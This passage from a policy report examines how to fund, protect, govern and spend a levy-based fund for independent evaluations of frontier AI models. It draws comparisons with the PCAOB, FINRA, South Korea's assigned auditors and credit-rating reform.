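The PCAOB has the first two protections, which is why nobody has quietly spent its fees on something else. The patent office now has a reserve that only it can use, but still needs Congress's permission to spend it. A fund for AI testing should have a reserve that the administrator can draw on without a vote, under conditions written into the statute.

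A trust protects money only if the trustees have a legal duty to spend it on the stated purpose and someone can take them to court for breaching that duty. Even then, a legislature can usually change the terms of a trust it created. The Department of Justice cites a 1967 presidential commission that thought federal trust funds belonged in the national budget because the government could change their programmes through legislation.

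Permitted uses need to be narrow, such as "evaluations of the models listed in section 2", because a broad term like "AI safety" could cover police software or a university building. A list of those who divert the money also needs a penalty attached, since the FCC's list of states that divert 911 fees has done little to change what New York and New Jersey do.

Auditors should check what a fund collects as well as what it spends. According to the FCC, eight states, the District of Columbia and Guam have no authority to audit telephone companies' payments, and only 14 of the 44 jurisdictions with that authority used it in 2023. A frontier AI fund would have perhaps ten payers, so it could afford to audit all of them every year.

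Developers who pay the levy can also help protect it, because they don't want their money spent on something else. An inventor who sued over the withheld patent fees lost on appeal in 2006, but a statute could give developers the right to sue if the government diverts the levy and require that any money recovered go back to the fund.

### Reasons to leave the money unprotected

Ring-fencing ties spending to what a charge raises. In 2023, emergency call charges across the United States covered about half of the estimated cost of the service, according to the FCC, though the share is approximate because states count their costs differently. Many states said that underfunding had made the service worse and delayed maintenance. Some states add money from general taxation, but a fund that relied on its levy alone would have no other money to cover a shortfall. The returned apprenticeship money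 also looks less scandalous if employers and colleges couldn't have used the £2 billion well, because a strict ring-fence would then have left it idle or encouraged the department to pay for poor courses.

Legislators also lose some control. The 1967 commission wanted the budget to cover the full range of federal activity, including borderline bodies unless there were exceptionally persuasive reasons to exclude them. When a fund sits outside the budget, nobody compares spending another $10 million on testing AI models with spending it on monitoring diseases. A protected fund can also outlive its purpose. If testing became cheap and routine, the fund's staff and evaluators would still have good reason to find new things to test.

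These objections are strongest against a levy with a fixed rate. If a public body must first approve a budget, it has to ask regularly what the work should cost. But yearly approval brings back the risk of a cap, as with patent fees. A reasonable compromise is to approve budgets for three years at a time and let the old budget continue if legislators can't agree on a new one. A full review every ten years would deal with a fund that had outlived its purpose. The levy should not expire automatically at each review, because the payers could then bargain over its renewal, as drug companies do over the FDA's fees.

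### A bad year for a $100 million fund

In a normal year, the illustrative fund spends $72 million on 24 evaluations, $18 million on six repeat tests and $10 million on administration. The stress test below assumes that receipts fall by 30 per cent, that developers release twice as many models as expected, or both. It also assumes that the fund still runs one repeat test for every four evaluations and spends $10 million on administration.

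| Situation | Receipts | Cost | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | $100 million | $100 million | None |
| Receipts fall by 30% | $70 million | $100 million | $30 million |
| Releases double | $100 million | $190 million | $90 million |
| Both | $70 million | $190 million | $120 million |

The USPTO planned to end 2026 with reserves of $1.617 billion, about 35 per cent of its yearly spending of $4.68 billion. A testing fund with a similar reserve would have $35 million in addition to its money for repeat tests. It could cope with the fall in receipts alone, but in the worst case it would have $105 million to spend and could test only 25 of the 48 releases with the usual repeats, or 31 without repeats.

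A reserve of $120 million would cover everything, but it would take years to build. It would also exceed a year's budget, and legislators tend to look for other uses for balances that large.

Charging developers for releases above the expected number would be cheaper. A charge of $3.75 million per release, which covers an evaluation and a quarter of a repeat test, would raise $90 million from 24 extra releases. The reserve would supply the other $30 million and have $5 million left. The statute would have to authorise the extra charge in advance, and developers could avoid some of it by bundling models, as with any fee per model. If half of the extra releases were minor updates that needed only a $1 million test, evaluations would cost $24 million less.

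The fund might still struggle to find people. If an evaluation takes ten people three months, the extra evaluations and repeat tests would need 75 more people for a full year. The administrator would have to line up some of them beforehand, through agreements that let it call on evaluators at short notice.

A simple rule might let the administrator draw on the reserve whenever receipts fell more than 10 per cent below the budget, or model releases exceeded the forecast by a quarter. Refilling the reserve is harder if a slump in revenue lasts. Suppose developers' revenue fell from $100 billion to $70 billion and stayed there. Replacing the $30 million over three years would mean raising $110 million a year, at a rate of about 0.157 per cent, which is above the illustrative ceiling of 0.15 per cent. Replacing it over six years would mean raising $105 million a year, the most the ceiling allows.

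## Governing the fund

A legislature must decide what kind of body will hold the fund and apply the rules on reserves, surpluses and permitted uses. It must also decide who sits on the body's board, who supervises the body and approves its budget, who can dismiss board members, which conflicts of interest disqualify them and what the fund must publish. The table shows the arrangements that would usually apply to four kinds of body if the statute left these questions open.

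| Decision | Government agency | Industry-funded SRO | Independent non-profit | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Political appointees or officials | Industry and independent governors | Directors from outside the industry | Trustees appointed under the trust deed |
| Supervisor | President or minister, and legislature | A government agency | A government agency, if the statute names one | The courts |
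| Budget approval | Legislature | Supervisor | Supervisor | Trustees, within what the trust holds |
| Removal of members | President or minister | The board | The board, or whoever appointed them | Trustees or a court |
| Conflict rules | Public-service ethics law | Its own rules, with the supervisor's approval | By-laws and the statute | Trustees' legal duty of loyalty |
| Publication | Officials choose, within freedom of information law | The board chooses | The board chooses | As the deed requires |

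### The host body

Kalkar and colleagues would keep the fund administrator separate from the body that licenses evaluators and reviews their work. If one body did both jobs, an evaluator that annoyed it could lose both its contracts and its licence. The body would also be reluctant to call a $3 million evaluation deficient after choosing and paying the evaluator.

Kalkar and colleagues would house the administrator inside the licensing body for efficiency. This weakens the separation, because a board has little independence if another organisation controls its staff, computers and legal advice. Kalkar and colleagues don't say who would appoint either board. The administrator should at least have its own directors, bank account and chief executive.

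A government agency could host the fund. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for Congress to create a new expert agency, and blame many present problems on stretching laws written for other industries. Thomas thinks a new agency would be the cleanest start but would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. An existing agency would be quicker. The obvious choice is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, but it gets only $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and the illustrative fund would spend ten times as much.

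The best argument for an SRO is that it can pay engineers industry salaries. A fund has less need to do this, because most of the expensive engineers would work for the evaluators it hires. A fund would also be a less attractive target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable espionage targets, but a fund administrator could do its job without holding any models.

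An independent non-profit therefore looks like the best host for the fund, with a government agency setting the levy. Kalkar and colleagues point out that licensing could also be done outside government, since the non-profit ABET has long accredited American engineering degrees using published criteria, expert review and formal appeals. A trust is good at holding money but awkward for making frequent purchases, so it would suit the reserve better than the whole fund.

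### The board

FINRA, the American brokerage regulator, has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, according to Thomas. He would give an AI regulator a similar board, with two or three more independent governors than industry ones. This margin gives limited protection, because industry governors who vote together would need only two independents for a majority, however large the board is.

Nguyen and colleagues mention concerns about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of public priorities. They cite no study measuring it, and there seems to be little research on whether boards with a public majority resist capture. Most of the evidence is complaints about FINRA's record.

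*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes several criticisms of FINRA. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label, though SLCG isn't neutral because it advises firms involved in securities litigation. At a congressional hearing in March, a critic called FINRA's revision of its rulebook a "path towards securities industry appeasement", according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026).

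These complaints suggest that a public majority doesn't guarantee strict regulation, but the industry seats may not be to blame, since regulators with no industry governors can be lenient too.

#### Elected seats and double approval

Thomas proposes two ways to make such a board harder to capture. Developers would jointly elect the industry governors, so no company would have its own seat. An independent candidate would need the support of majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independents, and the government supervisor could veto the result. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects and who have experience of adversarial oversight, more like activist investors than eminent professors.

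Requiring both independent and industry governors to approve new independents would keep out candidates beholden to industry, but also tough critics. On a board of seven independents and five industry governors, three industry votes could block any new independent. If two independents then left without being replaced, the board would be split five to five. To stop the industry governors from gaining power by rejecting candidates, retiring independents should stay until their successors take office.

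The board can't approve its first independent members because it won't exist yet, so Thomas would have the statute either name them or set up a selection committee of industry, civil-society, political and supervisory representatives.

#### Whether developers should have seats

Thomas argues that insiders can write rules better and faster. Their knowledge would also help a fund. A governor from a developer might know that a proposed test needs records no company keeps, or that an evaluator's quote is far too high. Developers that had a say in the budget might also be less inclined to sue over their bills.

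Industry governors would help run the organisation that hires their own companies' examiners. Thomas expects developers to want their rivals scrutinised, which might keep some of them honest. But all developers gain from a smaller budget and less intrusive tests, and they are few enough to coordinate easily.

For a fund, the case against industry seats is stronger, because experts can advise without voting. Kalkar and colleagues would bar developers and evaluators from governing the fund but let them comment on the technical parts of its requests for proposals. Thomas also proposes a standing committee of developers' safety officers who could warn the board directly about new risks. A fund could set up a similar committee and publish its advice.

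Other groups have a claim to seats. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, wants workers and civil society to help oversee AI, and Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations. The steering committee of the International Accord, the garment industry's factory-safety agreement, has equal numbers of members from the brands, which pay, and from trade unions, which represent the workers at risk. It is harder to say who should represent everyone a frontier model might harm. A minister who picked the groups could favour the government's supporters.

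### The supervisor

Any American agency that supervised the fund would answer to the president. Thomas writes that since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, presidents can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He would therefore choose a supervising agency for its expertise and rely on the private board beneath it for independence.

In July, Thomas favoured building the supervisor around CAISSI, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and keeping it in the Commerce Department. That choice now looks worse. The centre had already lost one director within days of his appointment in April, because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. His successor resigned after about three months. The centre then stopped publishing its reports on models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

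Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, cited two anonymous former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

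Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result, and some people think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. But critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute findings to please AI companies. Protecting a fund from industry therefore also means protecting it from politicians, because a developer that can't influence an evaluator directly may still be able to influence the president.

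Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued in September for independent standard-setting and auditing in place of a regulator under White House control. A fund could take a middle course by limiting its supervisor to setting the levy, approving the total budget, hearing appeals over bills and checking the accounts. The supervisor would have no say over individual evaluations. The SEC might then be a reasonable choice. Thomas's main objection to the SEC is that it can't judge tests for cyber or biological threats, and this role wouldn't require it to.

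#### Objections to self-regulation

An SRO is still possible. Under the White House's plan for carrying out its accord with developers, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton may permit industry leaders to establish one for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) would give a self-regulatory organization only a narrow role. He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. A pooled fund could create the same problem if its reports were the only check on developers. Kalkar and colleagues treat evaluations as evidence and leave the decisions to regulators and courts. This addresses Steele's concern only if some regulator has the power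 to act on that evidence.

Conservatives have also objected to self-regulatory organizations (SROs). The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the newspaper had published a case for abolishing SROs a year earlier, calling them an "administrative state inside the administrative state". The 2026 article still argues that one may suit AI, because the technology moves faster than federal rulemaking.

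An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) might not stay fast. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. Self-regulation fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. According to the analysis, a loosely supervised private body exercises public power without answering to the public, while close supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

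Cato proposes several specialised private bodies, each overseen by an agency that knows the subject. A cybersecurity body might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and a body for biological risks to the health department. Political trouble at one agency would then affect only part of the testing, though developers might seek out the most lenient body. A pooled fund could pay for all of these bodies. The fund also largely avoids Cato's dilemma, because a body that only buys evaluations can't fine a developer or block a model, and so needs less supervision.

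### The budget and its five accounts

Kalkar and colleagues suggest no amounts for their five accounts. The figures below add $10 million for grants and public reporting to the illustrative $100 million budget.

| Account | What it pays for | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Evaluations and monitoring | $72 million |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, incidents and checks on corrected models | $18 million |
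| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, proficiency tests and reusable methods | $8 million |
| Public reporting | Combined findings from many evaluations | $2 million |
| Administration and oversight | Register of evaluators, security, audits and appeals | $10 million |
| **Total** | | **$110 million** |

The administrator could spend the reserve only in response to documented risks or doubts about the evidence. Grants from the third account would be time-limited and open to all applicants, and anything they funded for the public would be available to everyone on equal terms. The people awarding grants would have no part in licensing evaluators or giving them contracts. Otherwise, an evaluator with a small grant might feel obliged to please the people deciding on a large contract.

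Separate accounts help only if the statute limits transfers between them. Otherwise, a government that wanted less testing could leave the total at $110 million and press the administrator to move $20 million from evaluations to training. A sensible rule might let the administrator move up to 5 per cent of the budget a year, require it to publish its reasons and forbid transfers out of the reserve.

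The four kinds of body differ most in who can cut their funding. An agency usually depends on the legislature, and CAISSI's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. An SRO or a non-profit with its own levy depends on its supervisor, as the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, depends on the SEC. The supervisor should have to accept or reject the budget as a whole, because line-by-line approval would let the supervisor cancel a test it disliked.

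A trust depends on whoever funds it. Meta put an initial $130 million into the trust for its Oversight Board, which was meant to support the board for six years, or about $22 million a year. The company has since added to the trust and announced more funding in May 2026.

The International Accord has a similar weakness because brands can choose whether to sign. It charges them on a sliding scale that also depends on how many have signed. An agreement with hundreds of members can absorb the loss of one, but if ten developers split $110 million equally and one left, each of the others would owe another $1.2 million, which might encourage a second to leave. The sliding scale is worth copying only if membership is compulsory.

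### Removing board members

Thomas would let only the board remove its members, and would give them staggered terms of more than four years so that they outlast a president's term. Staggering does little, however, if politicians choose the replacements. On a five-member board with five-year terms, one seat opens every year, so a president could fill four seats in a single term. With ten-year terms, the president could fill two.

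Thomas avoids this by having the board choose its own successors. The PCAOB lacks this protection because the SEC appoints its members and can dismiss them at will. A private board that selects its own members and has no power to punish anyone would probably be safer, though no court has considered a testing fund run this way. The board could independently decide only how to spend the money, because American law requires the government to control the levy.

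A board that nobody outside can remove might be captured and stay captured. The Oversight Board's rules partly address this by requiring separate trustees, who serve fixed terms, to agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. A testing fund could go further and let a court remove a director for listed reasons, such as hiding a conflict of interest or refusing to carry out the statute. The supervisor, a developer or an evaluator could ask the court to act, but none of them could dismiss a director alone.

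### Conflict rules

FINRA counts a governor as independent if the governor has no material business relationship with a member firm, according to Thomas. A fund for AI testing would need a wider definition. It should cover research grants, free computing credits, shares in developers, and jobs with evaluators that compete for the fund's contracts. It should also cover political ties, so that serving officials, candidates and party staff can't be directors.

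Rules on hiring people who have worked for AI companies should be specific, because vague ones are easy to abuse. The centre's first director lost his job over past work for Anthropic, and if a ban on such hires were optional, a president could enforce it only against people he disliked. A fixed cooling-off period, with exceptions that the board must explain in public, would make selective enforcement harder.

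Separating the oversight of studies from the review of their results also helps. At the Health Effects Institute, an air pollution research body that the motor industry helps fund, different committees do each job, so nobody reviews work they commissioned. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two large studies that had linked fine particles to early death. Industry groups had attacked the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them. This shows that a body can take an industry's money and still publish a result the industry dislikes, though one case can't prove that the structure works.

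A testing fund could have one committee choose the questions and another check the finished reports. An agency or a self-regulatory organization could do the same, but the division protects the work best when the two committees' members don't depend on the same person for reappointment.

### Publication

Kalkar and colleagues propose sharing different parts of an evaluation with different readers. The developer and the licensing body would get the full report, and so would a regulator or court if the developer had to correct something. Arbitrators would see only what they needed to settle a dispute. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous findings combined from many evaluations, and the public would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. The developer could respond and make corrections, but unresolved problems would stay on the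 record.

Nguyen and colleagues would add a classified level for details of dangerous capabilities. They want to define what it covers before the first test, because officials otherwise tend to classify more and more. Without limits, a government could hide an embarrassing result by calling it a security risk, and a developer could ask it to do so.

CAISSI's silence shows the danger of leaving publication to an agency's discretion, but an SRO's members or a non-profit's directors could also withhold bad news. The statute could instead require the fund to publish the public statement within 30 days of the final report. An official who wanted to remove a passage on security grounds would have to give written reasons to a judge, and the fund would still publish the rest on time. If the fund missed the deadline, the evaluator could publish the statement itself.

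## Choosing, assigning and paying evaluators

Once the fund's administrator has a board and a budget, it has to hire people to test particular models. Kalkar and colleagues describe most of the steps but set no timetable. By their account, leading developers average about two months between releases, so a slow procedure would produce reports on models that the developers had already replaced.

### From notice to final payment

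The timetable below follows one model through a $3 million evaluation by ten people. The developer gives 15 days' notice, then hands the model over 30 days before release, the longest period Hassabis proposed.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer gives notice of a release on day 45 and names the exact version |
| 1–3 | The administrator finds qualified evaluators on its list and checks them for conflicts |
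| 4–10 | Evaluators submit test plans with prices |
| 11–14 | A committee assigns the job, and the developer may challenge the choice |
| 15 | Access begins and the evaluator gets its first payment |
| 45 | The evaluator reports early findings on the worst dangers |
| 105 | The developer receives the draft report |
| 115 | The developer's response is due |
| 120 | The evaluator delivers the final report |
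| 150 | The fund publishes a short statement and makes the last payment |
| After 150 | A second evaluator repeats the work in one case out of four |

The separate licensing body would supply the list of qualified evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues want it to approve evaluators for defined kinds of work, so that an expert in classroom software doesn't automatically qualify to run hacking tests. Several evaluators could bid together if none had all the skills needed, but one would have to answer for the whole report. The licensing body should also finish its security checks before it lists anyone, because four days mid-timetable is not enough to vet ten people.

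Before testing, the evaluator writes a test plan that lists the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence needed. The evaluator has to justify any later changes to the plan, and reports the results of planned tests separately from exploratory findings. This makes it harder to run 20 tests and report only the five reassuring ones.

The committee considers price last. Suppose three bids come in at $2.2 million, $2.8 million and $3.1 million, and the cheapest leaves out biological weapons. The committee rejects that bid on technical grounds and compares prices only between the other two. The developer can challenge the winner over a documented conflict of interest or missing qualification, but not for being too slow or for having been harsh before.

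Some material may be too sensitive to leave the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see it there, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want developers to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The simplest safeguard is to keep the draft and every change the developer requests, so that the licensing body can compare them with the final report. If the developer fixes a fault, the evaluator tests the repair and checks that it hasn't caused new problems.

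Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding, which would lapse automatically once those conditions no longer held. The published statement should therefore name the version tested and the changes that would make the finding out of date. The developer also has to keep that version available for the back-check, with the same tools and settings. Otherwise the second team would be testing a different product, and a disagreement would not show that the first team's finding was wrong.

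### Payment terms

Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators for reaching milestones such as finishing data collection, handing over evidence that others can inspect and submitting the final assessment. Pay would not depend on the findings. The administrator would accept the work if certified people had done it and had followed the plan or justified any departures from it.

These milestones all come after the evaluator has started spending. Ten engineers at $1 million a year each cost about $833,000 a month, and computing might cost another $400,000. A small evaluator would struggle to cover that much until the fund pays. The fund could instead pay $1.2 million of the $3 million when access begins, $800,000 after data collection, $600,000 for the evidence and $400,000 at the end.

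The contract also has to say what happens if the developer withholds the data. Otherwise, an evaluator that can't finish collecting the data would miss a payment through no fault of its own, and might settle for partial access to get paid. A documented refusal by the developer should count as completing the milestone.

Auditors in the Gujarat trial earned accuracy bonuses by matching the back-checks, whether or not the factory passed, so the bonuses would not break the rule against paying for results. Kalkar and colleagues would reward good work with future assignments instead. The licensing body would review a sample of evaluations and mark each as accepted, accepted with corrections or materially deficient. Evaluators would have to redo unsupported analysis at their own expense, and those with serious failings would get no new work.

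The threat of losing assignments looks like the better incentive for AI evaluators. Losing two would cost an evaluator $6 million in income, probably more than any bonus a fund could offer. Reviewers can also judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion without requiring two teams to get the same score.

### Bidding, rotation, lottery or panel

| Method | Quality | Cost | Speed | Risk of favouritism |
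|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open bidding | High if the committee can judge the plans | Prices compete, but bids use up staff time | Slow | Moderate |
| Rotation | Depends on whose turn it is | Fixed fee | Fast | Low, but developers can predict the choice |
| Random assignment | About the average for the list | Fixed fee | Fast | Lowest |
| Standing panel | Good, since members gain experience | Retainers, even for idle teams | Fastest | High when the fund chooses or renews members |

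Bidding is expensive when jobs are frequent. If three evaluators bid for each of the illustrative fund's 30 yearly jobs, and each bid takes two engineers one week, the bids cost about $3.5 million a year, two-thirds of it for losing bids.

Rotation saves that money but lets a developer predict which evaluator comes next. If that evaluator has a reputation for being thorough, the developer can bring a small release forward to use up the evaluator's turn. A lottery prevents this. However, both methods can send a new team to a developer each time, and Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez point out that an auditor who knows the client may do better work, although a long relationship threatens the auditor's independence.

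Kalkar and colleagues would allow either rotation or competition, but a combination may work better. Evaluators could compete every three years for places on a standing panel. For each release, the administrator could draw lots among panel members who are available and have no conflict of interest. Open bidding would still suit longer studies that are not tied to a release date.

### Four evaluators and one model

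Suppose the panel has four members. Evaluator A accepted $400,000 of free computing from the developer last year, so the conflict-of-interest check excludes it. B has no spare staff. The administrator draws lots between C and D, and C gets the assignment.

If the fund then orders a back-check, only D can do it, and C knows this before writing its report. D knows that C will probably check D's work soon, so each has a reason to go easy on the other. If D were qualified to test for hacking but not biological weapons, there would have been no draw.

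B's lack of staff would also be predictable. Thirty jobs a year, each taking a team three months, would keep an average of seven and a half teams busy, and four evaluators with two teams each have only eight. Keeping one more team free for three months would cost about $2.5 million in salaries, but without some spare capacity the administrator would usually be hiring whoever was available.

Developers can shrink the market further by hiring evaluators themselves. Kalkar and colleagues note that Anthropic partnered with Accenture in September 2026 to build an evaluation practice. A strict conflict rule would presumably bar Accenture from assessing Anthropic's models for the fund. Places for new evaluators and agreements to borrow staff from foreign testing institutes would help more than a better-designed lottery.

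### South Korea's assigned auditors

South Korea has the largest experiment in assigning auditors. It followed an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding in 2015, according to Asia Economy's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views*. Listed companies can choose their auditors for six years, then the regulator assigns one for the next three. In 2022 the regulator notified 1,498 companies that it was assigning their auditors, 665 under the six-year rule and the rest for other reasons, Ji reported in *The Number of Auditor-Designated Companies Decreased by 80 This Year*.

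Korea changed who chooses the auditor but didn't create a pool, so the company still pays the auditor. Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* described a study by the Korean Accounting Association for the regulator, which found that average audit fees rose by 84.1 per cent between 2017 and 2021, while hours rose by 38.4 per cent. The reforms also included minimum audit hours and stricter checks of financial controls, so assignment doesn't explain the whole increase. But assigned auditors' fees rose by almost 45 per cent in 2020 alone, and the study concluded that companies had lost their bargaining power.

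A pooled fund would bargain on everyone's behalf, but with few evaluators to choose from, it might not get much better prices. The hourly cost of Korean audits rose by about 30 per cent, and the same increase in evaluators' salaries would add about $22.5 million a year to the illustrative fund's costs.

The findings on quality conflict:

- Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, studied an older Korean rule that assigned auditors only to certain companies. They found no improvement during the assigned periods.
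- The Korean Accounting Association found no clear improvement under the new rule.
- Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found better reporting, judging mainly by how much companies smoothed out their profits.
- *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation, Voluntary Auditor Appointments* (2025) also found an improvement, which faded when the assignment ended. But assigned auditors did no better overall than freely chosen ones who had served the client equally long.
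- *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025), in the same issue of the same journal, found that quality fell on average. It rose only where the previous auditor had stayed for six years or more.

The last two results suggest that much of the benefit came from changing auditors rather than from having the regulator choose them. Korean companies argued the same, though they had an obvious interest in choosing their own auditors again. These studies mostly infer audit quality from patterns in company accounts, which is much weaker evidence than the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Still, they give little reason to expect assignment to make evaluators more honest if nobody checks their work.

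Companies began choosing their own auditors again in 2023, and audit firms cut prices to win their business. Herald Business (2026) reported that average fees had fallen every year since, by about 7 per cent in total. The regulator now threatens to inspect auditors whose fees are abnormally low or whose hours drop sharply without good reason.

Korea has also had a small pool of auditors for large listed companies, because only the largest firms could be assigned to them. In July 2026 the regulator proposed letting mid-sized firms with top quality scores take some of this work if they set aside 1.5 times the usual cover for legal claims, according to Asia Economy's *Mid-Sized Accounting Firms with High Audit Quality*. An AI fund could similarly let a small evaluator with a good record take on models that are harder to test.

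### Why the United States never assigned credit raters

In 2010 the US Senate passed an amendment to stop banks from choosing who rated their packages of mortgages and other debts. *Credit Rating Agencies* (Franken, 2013), a speech by one of the amendment's two sponsors, explained the plan. The SEC would create a self-regulatory board made up mainly of investors, such as pension fund managers. The board would assign an agency to each new product, at first based on the agency's capacity and expertise, and later also on its record.

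The final Dodd-Frank Act kept the idea in section 939F but weakened the duty. It gave the SEC two years to study the matter, then required it to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", with no deadline for doing so. The Senate's version was the default unless the SEC preferred an alternative.

The SEC's staff published the study in December 2012, five months late, and set out the arguments without choosing a model. At the SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* in May 2013, S&P's representative warned that government assignment could slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital. The SEC then took no further action, according to Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete*.

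The plan faced difficulties as well as opposition. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024) reports the staff study's view that random assignment could reduce conflicts of interest, but might fail because a bank could still seek a second, more favourable rating. The market was also concentrated. Franken put the three largest agencies' share of these ratings at 91 per cent, so a board looking for capacity would at first have picked mostly those three. He hoped that rewarding accuracy would help smaller agencies grow.

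GAO (2012) counted seven alternative ways of paying rating agencies. None were in use, and some of their designers saw little point in developing them further because regulators seemed uninterested. The SEC already had a scheme to encourage agencies to rate products without being hired, but Franken said it had produced one or two ratings by the time of the study. Few firms will check a rival's work without pay, and AI evaluators probably wouldn't either.

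A law on AI testing could avoid both weaknesses. It could start assignment automatically on a fixed date, instead of waiting for an agency to write a rule. It could also specify that only the assigned evaluator's report meets the developer's legal duty. The developer could still pay for a more favorable second opinion, but could not use it in place of the first.

### Britain's skilled persons

Section 166 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority order an expert review of a particular firm. The firm pays for the review, whether the regulator appoints the expert (called a "skilled person") itself or approves the firm's choice.

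This arrangement needs no pooled fund, so a government could adopt it for AI much sooner. If a developer's model caused a serious incident, an agency could choose an evaluator, set the questions and send the developer the bill. But the testing usually starts after something has worried the regulator, and small developers have to pay its full cost.

Kalkar and colleagues would add a version of it to their fund, in which a panel of other evaluators examines disputed findings. They are inconsistent about who would pay, suggesting in one place that a regulator could charge the developer and in another that the money would come from the fund's protected reserve. The reserve is the better source for honest disagreements, because a developer with a good objection should not have to risk a $3 million bill to raise it. Charging the developer makes more sense when its delays or omissions made the second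 review necessary.

They also leave open what should trigger a review. A serious incident, two evaluations that disagree on a major danger, or a documented refusal of access would be reasonable triggers. The statute should list them, or developers will treat every review as an accusation and fight it.

### Signs that the system is failing

A fund that is the main buyer of evaluations can hold down the prices it pays. If it paid $2 million for the same work, the evaluator could afford about six people instead of ten for three months, after computing costs. The reports might look much the same at first, but falling hours, more junior teams and evaluators leaving the panel would show the problem earlier. The fund should therefore publish figures on all three, along with the prices it pays.

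Evaluators may also learn which methods the administrator likes and copy them. Their plans would then resemble previous winning plans, and back-checks would agree with the original reports because both teams had used the same test. It would be a bad sign if an outside researcher found a danger that every funded evaluation had missed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge. Under Kalkar and colleagues' rules, the licensing body reviews any change of scope or budget, which may discourage an evaluator from following up an odd result during the evaluation. It would help to set aside a tenth of each contract, or $300,000, for exploration without prior approval.

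Late access is easier to measure, because the administrator can record the days between assignment and full access and the number of planned tests the evaluator dropped. A team of ten that waits two weeks costs about $385,000 in salaries. The fund should bill the developer for those salaries and extend the evaluator's deadline by two weeks.

Some developers may refuse access altogether. Kalkar and colleagues would require a company that objects to a request to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would decide whether it was good enough. If the developer still refused, the report would list the dangers that nobody could assess, which would embarrass the developer. A fine might not trouble it much, because a model that brings in $10 billion a year earns more than $1 million an hour. The law would have to let an agency keep the model off the market until the evaluator got the access the arbitrator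 had ordered.
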